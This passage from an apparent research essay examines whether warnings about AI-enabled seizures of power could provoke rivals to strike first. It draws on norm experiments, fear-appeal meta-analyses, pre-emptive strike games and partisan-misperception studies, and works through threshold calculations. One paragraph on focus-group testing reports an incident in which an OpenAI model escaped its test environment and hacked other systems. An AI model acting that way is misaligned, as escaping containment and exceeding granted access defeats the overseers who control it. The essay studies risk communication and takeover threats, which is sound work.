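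Readers could also mistake the 23% for p, the chance that one particular rival makes an attempt. The 23% combines many routes and counts only successful attempts. It also assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and can be reliably controlled. Someone who thinks the first is 60% likely, and the second 50% likely if the first happens, should put the combined chance of these scenarios at about 7%. A faction that mistook the 23% for p would hold back at the game's original threshold of 50%, but would seize power if a persuasive warning lowered the threshold to 14%.

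Keeping such estimates secret would leave legislators to guess where safeguards are most needed. Authors could instead publish them but open with the obstacles on each route, such as a government's ability to stop a company, and then identify the missing safeguards that would reduce the risk most. Legislators would get much the same information, and a reader in high office would learn first why an attempt would probably fail.

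## What risk-communication research says: the Petrified Forest signs and fear appeals

Powerful people who read a warning about lock-in learn what other powerful people may be planning. Psychologists have tested whether news of other people's misconduct encourages more of it, and whether frightening messages lead people to protect themselves or to avoid thinking about the danger. Their subjects were mostly students, tourists and other members of the public, so the results apply only partly to heads of government and AI executives.

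### The signs at Petrified Forest

Visitors to Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona were taking more than a ton of fossilised wood a month, mostly one small piece at a time. The park put up prominent signs that gave the annual loss as 14 tons and described it as vandalism of the visitors' own heritage. The psychologist Robert Cialdini thought that signs like these could encourage theft.

His reasoning relies on a distinction between two kinds of social norm that Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren drew in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (1990). A descriptive norm is what most people do, and an injunctive norm is what most people approve or disapprove of. People follow descriptive norms because what others do is usually a good guide to what works, and injunctive norms because they expect approval or punishment. An official who calls tax evasion rampant to rouse the public against it conveys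 that it is wrong but also that it is normal.

Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, tested four signs on 2,655 visitors over five weeks. They placed the signs at the start of three paths and rotated them every two hours. Along each path they left 20 pieces of wood in marked spots, then counted how many were missing. The table gives the main wording of each sign and the share of pieces that visitors took.

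| | Negative wording | Positive wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Descriptive norm** | "Many past visitors have removed the petrified wood from the park": 7.92% | "The vast majority of past visitors have left the petrified wood in the park": 5.00% |
| **Injunctive norm** | "Please don't remove the petrified wood from the park": 1.67% | "Please leave petrified wood in the park": 5.33% |

The researchers had expected negative wording to strengthen both kinds of message, because people pay more attention to it. The plea not to take wood did much better than the other three signs combined, and the sign about many past thieves did worse than the other three combined. These differences would be unlikely to arise by chance alone (p = 0.003 and p = 0.012).

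The percentages come from small counts, with 5 of 300 pieces stolen under the best sign and 19 of 240 under the worst. The gap between the two descriptive signs could well be due to chance (p = 0.166). The best sign also carried a picture of a thief's hand under a red prohibition symbol, which may explain part of its lower theft rate. Most importantly, the researchers reported no results for paths without a sign, so they showed that the sign about past thieves was a poor choice among the four, but not that it caused more theft than having no sign. *The Impact of Normative Message Types on Off-Trail Hiking* reports a similar experiment among giant sequoias, in which negative injunctive signs again worked best.

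The park kept its old signs anyway. Rangers had interviewed visitors, who thought that hearing how much was stolen would make them less likely to steal. Officials may also be wrong about how a warning about lock-in would affect them, so asking whether it would tempt them may not be a reliable way to test it.

Fewer than 5% of visitors took wood when they had the chance, but with about a million visitors a year, the losses were still serious. The park's figure was accurate but left out that nearly all visitors left the wood alone. Cialdini and colleagues recommend presenting bad conduct as rare and unacceptable when that is true.

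### Why rival leaders are not tourists

Like the least successful sign, the warning "Everyone is trying to consolidate power" condemns a behavior while making it sound normal. It is also less accurate than the park's figure, because nobody has shown that most of the people who could seize power are trying to.

But a tourist who leaves the wood alone loses nothing when others steal, so news of other thefts can affect the tourist only by making theft look acceptable or worthwhile. A faction whose rival is about to seize power has a reason to act even if it finds seizures repugnant, because otherwise it gets L instead of M in the two-faction game. The message raises p, so it could do more harm among rivals than among tourists, even if it doesn't change anyone's view of what is normal.

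Other differences suggest a smaller effect. A visitor has little at stake and decides within minutes of reading a sign, while a coup takes much more preparation. In Cialdini's theory, a norm guides behaviour directly only while it has the person's attention. A head of state also has advisers and intelligence services to judge what rivals are doing, so one more article may not change the estimate much.

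Disapproval may also have less force against a ruler who expects to hold power forever, since such a ruler has little reason to fear what people will think afterwards. The people whose help a plotter still needs resemble the tourists more closely, because there are many of them, each contributes a little, and each looks to colleagues for guidance. An officer or engineer may find it easier to refuse to help with a coup after hearing that most colleagues would refuse, but refusing may look pointless if everyone is said to be choosing sides already. Injunctive messages may therefore be more useful for potential accomplices than for leaders, at least until AI systems can replace the accomplices.

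In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants raced each other by repeatedly choosing between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe development moved them forward one step, while Unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

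Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. They were substantially more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so. Falling behind also seemed to make them more likely to choose it, though the evidence was weaker. These patterns come from 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, but the researchers looked for them only after their two planned hypotheses had failed. The players also saw their rival's actual moves rather than reading claims about them, and all they could lose to that rival was a race in an experiment. With those reservations, the experiment suggests that news of a rival's recklessness can influence people more than a higher risk figure.

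A Gallup survey provides a similar hint. It found that 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons for the US and 48% opposed it. Support rose to 53% for a scenario in which other nations developed them first. Respondents may have wanted to imitate those nations or to defend against them, and the survey doesn't distinguish between these motives.

### How frightening messages work

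Many warnings about lock-in are fear appeals, which try to frighten people into following a recommendation by describing what will happen if they don't. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why some fear appeals work and others fail.

In Witte's model, a person first judges the threat by its severity (how bad the harm would be) and their susceptibility (how likely it is to happen to them). If the threat seems small, they pay no further attention to it. Otherwise they go on to judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they are able to carry it out (self-efficacy).

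People who feel threatened by the same warning can respond differently, depending on the second judgement. Those who think they can protect themselves try to control the danger, for instance by getting a vaccine. Those who don't think they can try to control their fear instead, and may avoid the subject, deny the risk or dismiss the message as manipulation.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, the average person who saw the more frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. Messages with an efficacy statement, which tells people that they can take the recommended action or that it will work, had an effect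 of 0.43, against 0.21 for messages without one.

This supports a mild version of the theory. Efficacy statements help, but frightening messages without them still worked on average, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message or audience for which fear appeals reliably backfired. The University of Waterloo's *Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns* contrasts these findings with a 2013 meta-analysis in which threat and efficacy each had an effect only when the other was high. That result is closer to Witte's model, but it comes from just six studies.

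In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages did not clearly work better than moderately frightening ones. An author who has already explained that lock-in would be permanent may therefore gain little by making the description more frightening.

### Which action would protect someone who could seize power?

Most of the studies in the 2015 meta-analysis dealt with health, where the protective action is usually harmless to others. Its finding that fear appeals do not backfire means only that people did not move away from the recommendation. In Witte's terms, a leader who responds to a warning about lock-in by seizing power is controlling the danger by the means that look most effective, rather than denying it.

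A citizen who reads the same warning might write to a legislator, but a head of state or chief executive can do much more alone, and a typical warning explains how. Saying that AI removes the need for accomplices raises a leader's belief that he or she could seize power (self-efficacy), and saying that the resulting control would last forever raises the belief that a seizure would achieve its aim (response efficacy). In the two-faction game, both beliefs contribute to q. Even if an author leaves out any remedy, perhaps to avoid sounding political, the warning still describes seizing power as something that would work for a leader.

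Denial could even be the safer reaction in this audience. Rendall and colleagues argue that states' disbelief in superintelligence may make preventive war less likely. The usual advice to add an efficacy statement therefore holds only if the recommended action protects the reader without threatening the rival.

Joint action is also harder to believe in than a vaccine, which protects a person whatever a rival does. A leader has to believe that the other side will accept the safeguards too, and that they will arrive in time. Suppose a warning has lowered L from 0 to −3 in the two-faction game, with q still at 0.6. Safeguards that work would raise L to 4, and the leader thinks there is a probability a that they will. The expected value of L is then 4a − 3(1 − a) = 7a − 3, and the threshold becomes

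p* = 3 / (9 − 7a).

If the leader thinks the safeguards have no chance of working, the threshold is 33%. It returns to the original 50% only when the leader puts that chance (a) at about 43%. If the leader puts it above about 86%, holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does. Merely mentioning a remedy will do little to sway a leader who thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of working, since that raises the threshold only to 36%.

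Two further results from the meta-analysis suggest caution. Fear appeals had about twice the effect when they recommended a one-time action (0.43) as when they recommended an ongoing one (0.21). A seizure of power is a single act, while restraint has to continue for years. Messages that stressed severity alone had no clear effect on behaviour, though they changed attitudes and intentions. Messages that stressed both severity and susceptibility changed all three. If this applies to leaders, telling one faction that it is a likely victim could be more dangerous than describing how bad lock-in would be for everyone.

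### Message tests on AI risk

Researchers have recently tested many messages about AI, mostly to learn what persuades the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 people in the United States to find out which would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. The messages covered six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages.

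Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and messages about existential risk ranked lowest. This method compares messages only with each other and has no control group, so it cannot show how much any of them would persuade people. Concentrated power was not among the themes, and inequality, perhaps the nearest one, did poorly. Yet in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, an Institute for Family Studies survey of US voters, a statement that AI is installing "a rich and powerful elite" was among the two with the highest net agreement. These results are compatible, since people can agree with a claim about elites and still care more about their children's safety.

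Engagious, an opinion research firm, did test a message that included the misuse of power. For *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), it held focus groups in July and August with conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions as they listened to a script. The most successful script started with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moved on to future ones, including people using AI to gain control over others. It ended with six specific policies.

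In the first round, the script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious then replaced the warnings with a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. Both groups then found future dangers much more plausible. This creates a difficulty for warnings about lock-in, because a real example of somebody preparing to seize power would probably persuade the public best but would also give that person's rivals the strongest reason to raise p.

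Participants in the first round supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners might therefore win some safeguards by talking about jobs and children, without telling any faction that a rival is dangerous. But the policies mostly restrain companies and foreign buyers of chips, and none limits what a president may do with AI. Such a campaign could leave officials more powerful. Some conservative men also worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. These were focus groups, and the script combined many elements, so nobody can tell how much the passage about control contributed.

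Larger experiments have dealt with other questions. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of doom crowds out concern about present problems. According to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative, they ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, and concern about current harms stayed high even after dramatic warnings. Two experiments reported in *How scientific consensus messaging promotes public support* (2026) are closer to the question of joint action. Messages about scientific consensus on AI worked more through hope when people thought scientists could cooperate effectively. But that finding concerns cooperation among scientists and may not apply to rivals deciding whether to trust each other.

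On arms races, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an older experiment in which most messages hardly changed Americans' preferences. The one exception reduced support for more U.S. investment in military AI by 27%. People who read that message were also more likely to see the survey's two policy statements as incompatible.

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a small pilot with 42 people from a LessWrong channel on Telegram, is the closest thing to a test of pre-emption. Before estimating the chances of future cooperation, about half the participants imagined being the US president as China prepared to hand over its systems, including its military, to a rapidly self-improving AI. Their advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike, and about eight people (38%) authorised it. This group gave higher estimates of cooperation than the other group.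 For instance, they put the chance of mutual inspections of AI laboratories at 28%, compared with 23%.

Only people who read the scenario answered the question about striking, so the pilot does not show that the scenario made anyone more willing to strike. It does suggest that a frightening scenario can make cooperation seem more likely to people who have just considered attacking. A survey about cooperation alone would therefore miss part of the reaction.

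Few studies test messages on officials. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports a test on US state legislators in which narratives about AI were as persuasive as expert information. State legislators are a realistic audience for proposals about safeguards, but few could seize national power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired flag officers, but did not compare messages. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership.

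None of these studies measures how different warnings change people's willingness to seize power first, and none tests messages on serving heads of government, military commanders or AI executives. The evidence about wording is therefore indirect, and the recommendation to use injunctive messages with a joint remedy is a reasonable guess.

### One warning in two versions

A short example shows what the guess would mean in practice. The first version relies on a descriptive norm:

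> Advanced AI could let a small group take control of a country and keep it. Everyone with access to the best systems is already trying to consolidate power. Anyone who hesitates will be shut out for good.

The second uses an injunctive norm, with negative wording, and offers a joint remedy:

> Advanced AI could let a small group take control of a country and keep it. No president, general or company should use it that way, and nobody should help them. A bill before the legislature would put all three under the same limits on the same day, with inspectors whom every party has approved.

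Both messages start with the same danger, so a legislator learns from either one why the bill matters. The second leaves out the claim that rivals are already acting, and gives a frightened leader a way to respond that does not frighten others. It is honest only if such a bill exists and has a fair chance of passing. It would also be the wrong message if there were good evidence that a particular person was preparing a coup, because the people able to stop the coup would need to know who it was.

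The two versions differ in several ways, so comparing them directly would not show which difference mattered. A better experiment would test each norm with and without the remedy, making four versions, and include a group that read nothing. Since visitors at Petrified Forest predicted that the park's signs would deter them, participants should play a game for real money in which striking first pays only if the rival is likely to strike. The researchers would also need to measure support for the bill, because a warning that calms people without winning safeguards would not reduce the danger.

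## Telling people that their rivals will keep to the rules: experiments on pre-emptive harm

Researchers use games played for real money to study why people attack first. Each player can pay a small sum to disable the other, and gains nothing from doing so except safety. Few of these experiments test the effects of messages, but they show how often people attack out of fear and what makes such attacks less common. These findings help in judging the political experiments, which do test messages.

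### A red button and a stranger

*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017) describes the Preemptive Strike Game, which the same three researchers introduced in 2013. Two strangers sit at separate computers, each with 1,500 yen and a red button on the screen. If neither presses the button within 60 seconds, both keep all their money. Whoever presses first pays 100 yen, while the other player loses 1,000 yen and can no longer strike back.

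Both players do best when neither presses the button, yet almost half of them pressed it. They may have done so out of fear or to finish ahead of the other player. To separate these motives, the researchers ran a version in which only one player had a button. That player had nothing to fear, and only one of 26 pressed. In *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a thesis on these experiments, Simunovic concludes that many people will attack simply because the other player could harm them, even if that player has no reason to.

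Dividing the players into groups made little difference. In 2013, 32% attacked a member of the other group and 29% attacked a member of their own. In 2017 the researchers sorted 176 students by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky, and 19.3% attacked whether the other player was in their own group or the other one. They also lowered the stakes, so that players started with 1,000 yen and a victim lost 500.

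The threshold belief, calculated as in the two-faction game, shows how much less players have to fear when they would lose less from an attack. The table assumes that players care only about money and that, if both press, each is equally likely to press first.

| Payoff in yen | 2013 version | 2017 version |
|---|---|---|
| Neither presses (R) | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Only this player presses (S) | 1,400 | 900 |
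| Both press (M) | 950 | 700 |
| Only the other player presses (L) | 500 | 500 |
| **Threshold belief (p\*)** | **18%** | **33%** |
| **Players who pressed** | **29% to about 50%** | **19%** |

In 2013 the share of players who pressed was above the threshold, so a player who knew the true figure would have done better by pressing too. In 2017 the share was below the threshold, so a player who knew it would have had a reason to wait. Announcing the true attack rate before play would therefore probably have made the 2013 players more aggressive and the 2017 players less so. Honest reassurance can change a decision only when the true risk is below the threshold and people believe it is above. The lower stakes may not account for the whole drop in attacks, because the two versions also differed in other ways (the 2017 players had 30 seconds, for instance).

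Liu, Song and Li (2022), in *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, ran the game with 140 Chinese students. When both players had a button, 57% attacked. When only one had a button, 32% still attacked, compared with one in 26 in Japan. The instructions may explain the difference. The 2017 Japanese instructions avoided words such as "attack" and "defense", but the Chinese ones described pressing the button as a way to prevent the other player from causing a loss, apparently even when the other player couldn't cause one. If so, some of these students may have attacked a harmless stranger because the instructions presented an attack as protection.

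Liu and colleagues then gave everyone a blue button too. If either player pressed it, both lost 10 coins and neither could attack after that. Among the 69 players whose opponent also had a red button, the number who pressed red fell from 39 to 9, and 32 pressed blue. Experience may explain part of the fall, since everyone had already played the ordinary game, and attacks also became rarer among players who had nothing to fear. But many of the attackers evidently wanted protection and preferred to get it without ruining anyone.

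The blue button is a symmetric safeguard because it binds both players at the same cost. It is also much easier to use than any real safeguard, because either player can impose it alone and at once, while a president has no such way to disarm a rival faction.

Hope also seems to matter. In *Preemptive strikes*, players struck more often when they ran a greater risk of attack, partly because the risk left them less hopeful. Liu and colleagues found that players whose opponent could attack reported more hope. But the researchers had asked how strongly players hoped that the other person would not press the button, and players whose opponent had no button had little reason to hope for that. In both studies, hope was associated with fewer attacks, although the link was weak in the Chinese data.

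Factions are groups, and *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) tested whether the result changes when groups play. Individuals and groups of three played against each other in every combination. The researchers expected players facing a group to attack most often, because people tend to fear groups more than individuals. Instead, groups facing one person attacked most often. One explanation the researchers consider is that the two sides had unequal power to attack.

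### When players can build weapons

In the first-strike game (Abbink and de Haan, 2014), two players build up earnings over many rounds. In any round, one can wipe out the other's earnings and most of what the other could still earn. The victim can never strike back, so an attack makes the attacker safe but earns no money. The researchers ran four versions to separate the effects of nastiness, the fear of it, and trust. In *Data for: Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink (2016) reports no pure nastiness but a strong fear of it. Up to 80% of players struck, though mutual trust could reduce hostility considerably.

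Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, added weapons to this game. They recruited 228 undergraduates at Monash University in Australia, who played in pairs for 13 rounds and earned a few dollars in each of the first 12. In those 12 rounds a player could buy one "rocket" for A$1, and in any round a player could pay A$1.50 to strike. If the striker had more rockets, the other player lost all past earnings, 90% of future earnings and the ability to strike. If the two had the same number, both players suffered these losses, and if the striker had fewer, only the striker did. Players who cared only about money, and knew that their opponents did too, would never have struck or bought a rocket.

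| Version of the game | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|
| Players start level and see each other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| Players start level and cannot see each other's rockets | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead, and both can see it | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| As above, but players can also share A$7 each round | 7 of 26 (27%) |

When players could see each other's rockets, one player gained a lead in 17 pairs, and in nine of these the leader struck immediately. When rockets were hidden, one player gained a lead in 16 pairs, but none of these players struck, since neither player in a pair could tell who was ahead. This is a problem for Forethought's proposal to publish what AI systems can do, because publication could also show a leading faction that it would win. But secrecy did not make the players feel safe. They spent about as much on rockets as players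 who could see each other's (A$7.60 against A$7.22 on average). Secrecy also deters only players who take seriously the chance that they are behind, and a faction may be too sure of its lead to be deterred.

Narrow leads were especially dangerous. When one player started half a rocket ahead, 15 of the 21 strikes came while the gap was still half a rocket. Seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets, large enough for the leader to wait and see what the other player did. The leading AI companies, with only months between them, are closer to the half-rocket case. But these results don't show that one company should pull far ahead, because the winner in this game gains no power over anybody. A player with a safe lead has no reason to use it, whereas a real faction with the same lead might be tempted to rule.

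Letting players share A$7 each round worked by raising R, the value of continuing in peace, without anyone having to persuade them that their opponents were trustworthy. A strike ended the bargaining for good, and all but two of the 19 peaceful pairs reached agreement every time.

*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) uses another game to study preventive rather than pre-emptive attacks. A rising power makes an offer, and a declining power either accepts it or fights. The odds of winning then shift towards the rising power, and the two bargain again. Declining powers started fewer wars when the shift was smaller and when the rising power could commit itself. Communication and repeated interaction also reduced the number of wars. The result for communication suggests that words can calm even a side with good reason to worry about the future. But a warning about lock-in describes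 a very large shift in power, after which the loser would have no further chance to bargain.

### A rival who is hostile but harmless

An alternative to persuading people that a rival doesn't want to hurt them is to make it unable to do so. Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk (2015), in *What Makes People Go to War?*, found in a two-group experiment that removing the threat from the other group greatly reduced aggression and led to "full peace". But the other group then had no decision to make, so its opponents knew that it could not hurt them and had no evidence that it wanted to.

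Columbus, Thielmann and colleagues (2023), in *Parochial reciprocity*, separated these two things by having 973 American Democrats play against Republicans in teams of three. Each player had 100 units of money to keep, give to their own team or spend on harming the other team. A unit given to the team paid half a unit to each of its three members. A unit spent on harm paid the team the same amount but also took half a unit from each of the three opponents. Harming the other team therefore cost a player no more than giving to their own, and brought their team no extra benefit.

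The Republicans chose how much harm to attempt, knowing that it would take effect only half the time. Each Democrat then made two decisions, one for if the harm took effect and one for if it did not. The Republicans' intentions were the same in both cases. On average, the Democrats spent 22.5 units on harm when the Republicans could hurt them and 16.6 when they could not, about a quarter less. The Democrats' beliefs about Republicans and concern for their welfare together explained only part of the remaining aggression.

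Democrats' beliefs about Republicans mattered only when the Republicans could hurt them. In that case, Democrats who expected little harm spent about 20 units on doing harm, while those who expected a lot spent about 25. When the Republicans could not hurt them, the figures were about 16 and 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Democrats' expectations of their own teammates mattered more. Those who thought their teammates would do little harm spent about 13 units on doing harm themselves, and those who expected them to do a lot spent about 27. This resembles the effect of descriptive norms on tourists, and may apply to a plotter's possible accomplices too. But Columbus and colleagues measured these beliefs without trying to change them, and people who wanted to do harm may have assumed that their teammates did too.

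### What partisans believe about their opponents

Voters face a slower version of the same problem. Those who think the other party will break democratic rules may want their own side to break them first. Braley, Lenz and Adjodah (2023) call this the subversion dilemma in *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*. In their survey of 1,973 people, US partisans were more willing to subvert democratic norms the more they believed their opponents were willing to do so. This could just mean that people who would break the rules assume everybody else would too.

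Braley and colleagues ran two experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 participants, in which they showed partisans that their opponents were more committed to democratic norms than the partisans had thought. Participants who learned this became more committed to the norms themselves and less willing to vote for candidates who break them. Because the researchers changed the belief, the effect cannot be due only to people projecting their own attitudes onto others. But the outcomes were survey answers, and a voter risks much less by giving up on breaking the rules than a general would by giving up on a coup.

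Braley and colleagues also conclude that aspiring autocrats may cause democratic backsliding by accusing their opponents of subverting democracy. A warning about AI-enabled lock-in would help them make that accusation. A president who wanted emergency powers over AI companies could quote it to argue that a company executive was about to take over, and the executive could quote it to argue the same about the president.

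Freitag, Kiemes and Wuttke, in *Replication of "Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding"*, repeated the study in Germany and again found that people became less willing to undermine democratic norms after learning about their opponents' real views. Germany has several large parties, so the effect is not limited to two-party systems like that of the United States. This matters because a contest over AI could also involve more than two factions.

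A much larger American study, *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (2024), compared this kind of correction with other approaches. Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues collected 25 short treatments from academics and practitioners and tested them on 32,059 people. Many reduced dislike of the other party, and the best of these highlighted sympathetic, relatable people with different political beliefs. The treatments that most reduced support for undemocratic practices either corrected misperceptions of the other party's views or highlighted the threat of democratic collapse. So getting people to keep to the rules is a separate task from making them like their rivals, and leaders who detest each other might still be open to evidence that the other side will hold back.

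The threat of collapse did surprisingly well, given that the treatment is a warning. Voelkel and colleagues therefore provide some evidence that people can become more restrained after hearing about a grave political danger. But when a democracy collapses, ordinary supporters of both parties stand to lose, whereas lock-in has a winner, and a leader who hears about it may hope to be that winner. The result is encouraging for warnings that stress what everybody would lose, but we can infer little from it about warnings that describe what the winner would gain.

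Adjodah worked on both the megastudy and the original paper, so the megastudy is not a fully independent check. A different team ran the German replication. In *How to reduce partisan animosity*, Grossmann (2023) introduces an interview with the sociologist Robb Willer about the megastudy and reports that such effects lasted, but doesn't say for how long. Reassurance about AI would have to work for years and survive many suspicious events, such as a rival's secret project or a sudden jump in its models' abilities.

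The best evidence on officeholders comes from *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices* (2023), for which Druckman, Kang and colleagues surveyed 534 state legislators. The legislators were less hostile to the other party than the general public was, and less supportive of undemocratic practices and partisan violence. But they vastly overestimated how undemocratic the other party's voters were, while judging their own party's voters more accurately. Correcting this mistake reduced the legislators' own support for undemocratic practices.

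This suggests that political experience does not protect people from exaggerated fears, but that evidence can still change their minds. It is weaker evidence about fears of rival leaders, because Druckman and colleagues corrected the legislators' beliefs about voters, not about other politicians. An AI executive who fears a takeover is worried about a president or a competitor, and learning what the public thinks will not reveal what that person is planning.

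Corrections can also fail when people hear competing information that supports their original fears. *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support* (Druckman, 2023) tested this combination and found that the correction had no effect. Druckman argues that such competition is normal in a democracy, where opponents either question a correction or offer evidence against it. Rivals in AI would hear plenty of competing information, including from people who warn about lock-in. If an author describes at length how a rival could seize power and then adds that the rival probably won't, the description may cancel the reassurance.

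### What an outsider's statement can do

Someone who warns about lock-in is usually an outsider to the contest. *War or Peace?* (Jing, Gries and colleagues, 2017) tested how statements by outsiders affect people who can strike first, using the red-button game with players from different countries. Each American player started with $14. Whoever pressed the button first kept $12 and left the other player with nothing.

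They began with 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students, who saw the national flag of each opponent. Chinese and Japanese students attacked each other and Americans more often than they attacked their compatriots. Players were also more likely to attack if they had earlier described relations between the two countries as competitive.

In a second experiment, the researchers showed 127 American adults real CNN interviews in which experts discussed economic ties between the United States and China. Some interviews presented these ties more positively than others. The positive interviews reduced attacks on Chinese players but not on Japanese ones. The negative interviews increased attacks on Chinese players and made the Americans angrier about China's rise. Jing and colleagues judged most attacks in the study to be defensive.

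The experiment was small, and none of the participants had the power to start a war. But the interviews changed how often Americans attacked strangers, even though they were about economic relations and not about whether Chinese participants would press the red button. A warning about AI that presents relations between two countries as a contest only one can win could have a similar effect, even if it doesn't accuse anybody of planning a seizure.

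Baliga and Sjöström's model of a provocateur relies on the provocateur, an outsider, knowing the character of one player, A, better than the other player, B, does. If A is a moderate who would attack only out of fear, a hostile statement from the outsider can make B expect an attack from A. B then becomes more likely to attack, so A, expecting this, attacks too. The statement has to be public because A reacts to what B has heard.

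In the model, an outsider's influence depends on the kind of conflict. When each side prefers to match the other, a hawkish outsider can set off a fight, but a dovish outsider cannot manipulate the players. They know that a dovish outsider would call for calm whatever the facts were, so the call gives them no new information. In a game of Chicken, where each side prefers to back down if the other attacks, the hawkish outsider loses this influence. A dovish outsider can persuade one player to be more restrained, but the other player responds by becoming more aggressive.

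In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) work out when each kind of conflict arises. Players prefer to match each other when conflict does little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, a player has less reason to attack if it expects the other to attack. Most warnings about lock-in describe a large advantage from moving first. If rivals believe these warnings and do not expect a fight to be very harmful, they will prefer to match each other, which is when hawkish outsiders do the most damage and calls for calm are least effective.

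Calls for calm worked better in Evdokimov and Garfagnini's experiment than the model predicts. Still, the model highlights a useful feature of Braley and colleagues' correction. These researchers were also outsiders, but they had surveyed the other side and could report what its members had said. A researcher who wants to calm two AI rivals needs evidence that the rivals don't already have, and a reputation for publishing bad news as readily as good.

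Who hears the evidence also matters. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) separates three kinds of uncertainty between adversaries. Mistrust is one side's doubt about the other's aims or strength. Misperception comes from an imperfect view of what the other side has done. Misunderstanding is one side's doubt about how the other has interpreted events, or how much the other now trusts it. If Athens enlarged its navy to preserve the status quo and Sparta saw a threat, Athens would not realise it had caused alarm if it thought Sparta understood its aim.

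Even if a private briefing convinces one faction that its rival has good intentions, the faction still doesn't know whether the rival trusts it, and a frightened rival may strike first. If both factions hear the same evidence together, from a source they both accept, each also learns what the other has been told.

### If the rival does mean to seize power

Partisans in these studies exaggerated the threat from their rivals, so the truth reassured them. Nobody has measured whether AI executives, generals and heads of government exaggerate the danger from each other. If a rival is planning to seize power, the assurance that it will keep to the rules is false and may persuade people who could have stopped it to do nothing.

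Even a true statement about rivals in general may not reassure a leader. A voter can take comfort from learning that nine in ten opponents respect the rules, since the tenth can do little alone, but one successful seizure of power is enough for lock-in. If a leader has five rivals, each with an independent 10% chance of attempting a seizure, the chance that at least one will try is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. That is below the original threshold of 50% but far above the 14% to which a persuasive warning could lower the threshold. For the combined chance to fall to 14%, each rival's chance would have to be about 3%.

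Leaders therefore need evidence about particular rivals. A survey will not provide it, because a leader planning a coup would have far more reason to lie than an anonymous voter.

A small calculation shows how good the evidence would have to be. Suppose a faction thinks that its rival is 60% likely to attempt a seizure, and then an inspector reports that the rival is innocent. The inspector always clears an innocent rival but also clears a guilty one with probability e. After the report, the faction should put the chance of an attempt at

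0.6e / (0.6e + 0.4).

If the threshold is 50%, the report is good enough when e is no more than about 67%, so even an inspector who misses most plots could persuade the faction to wait. If a warning has lowered the threshold to 14%, e can be no more than about 11%, so the inspector would have to catch at least eight plots out of nine. A warning that makes a seizure look easy and defeat look permanent therefore also makes reassurance much harder, even if it doesn't mention the rival.

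Few people outside a government or an AI company could honestly claim that kind of accuracy. An author who has no good evidence about a rival's intentions should not vouch for them. It may be easier to find out whether the rival could seize power if it tried, for example by checking how many people would have to approve an order to its autonomous weapons. If the author finds that an attempt would fail, they can say so without judging the rival's character, and a faction can rely on that finding even if the rival turns out to be hostile.

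## Stressing mutual vulnerability: nuclear winter and the AI race

Under mutual vulnerability, even a successful attempt to seize power could ruin the side that makes it. Each rival therefore has a reason to hold back, whether or not it trusts the other. Scientists made this argument about nuclear war in the 1980s, and some researchers now make it about AI that its builders cannot control.

### A first strike that would ruin the attacker

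Nuclear deterrence relied on the fear of retaliation, so a government able to destroy all its enemy's weapons in one surprise attack might hope to escape unharmed. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks described a danger that existed even if the enemy could not retaliate. Nuclear explosions would set fire to cities and forests, and the smoke could block out sunlight. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan modelled the consequences in the *Science* paper *Nuclear winter* (1983). They predicted months of subfreezing temperatures after a large war, and thought that even 100 megatons of explosions could severely affect the climate.

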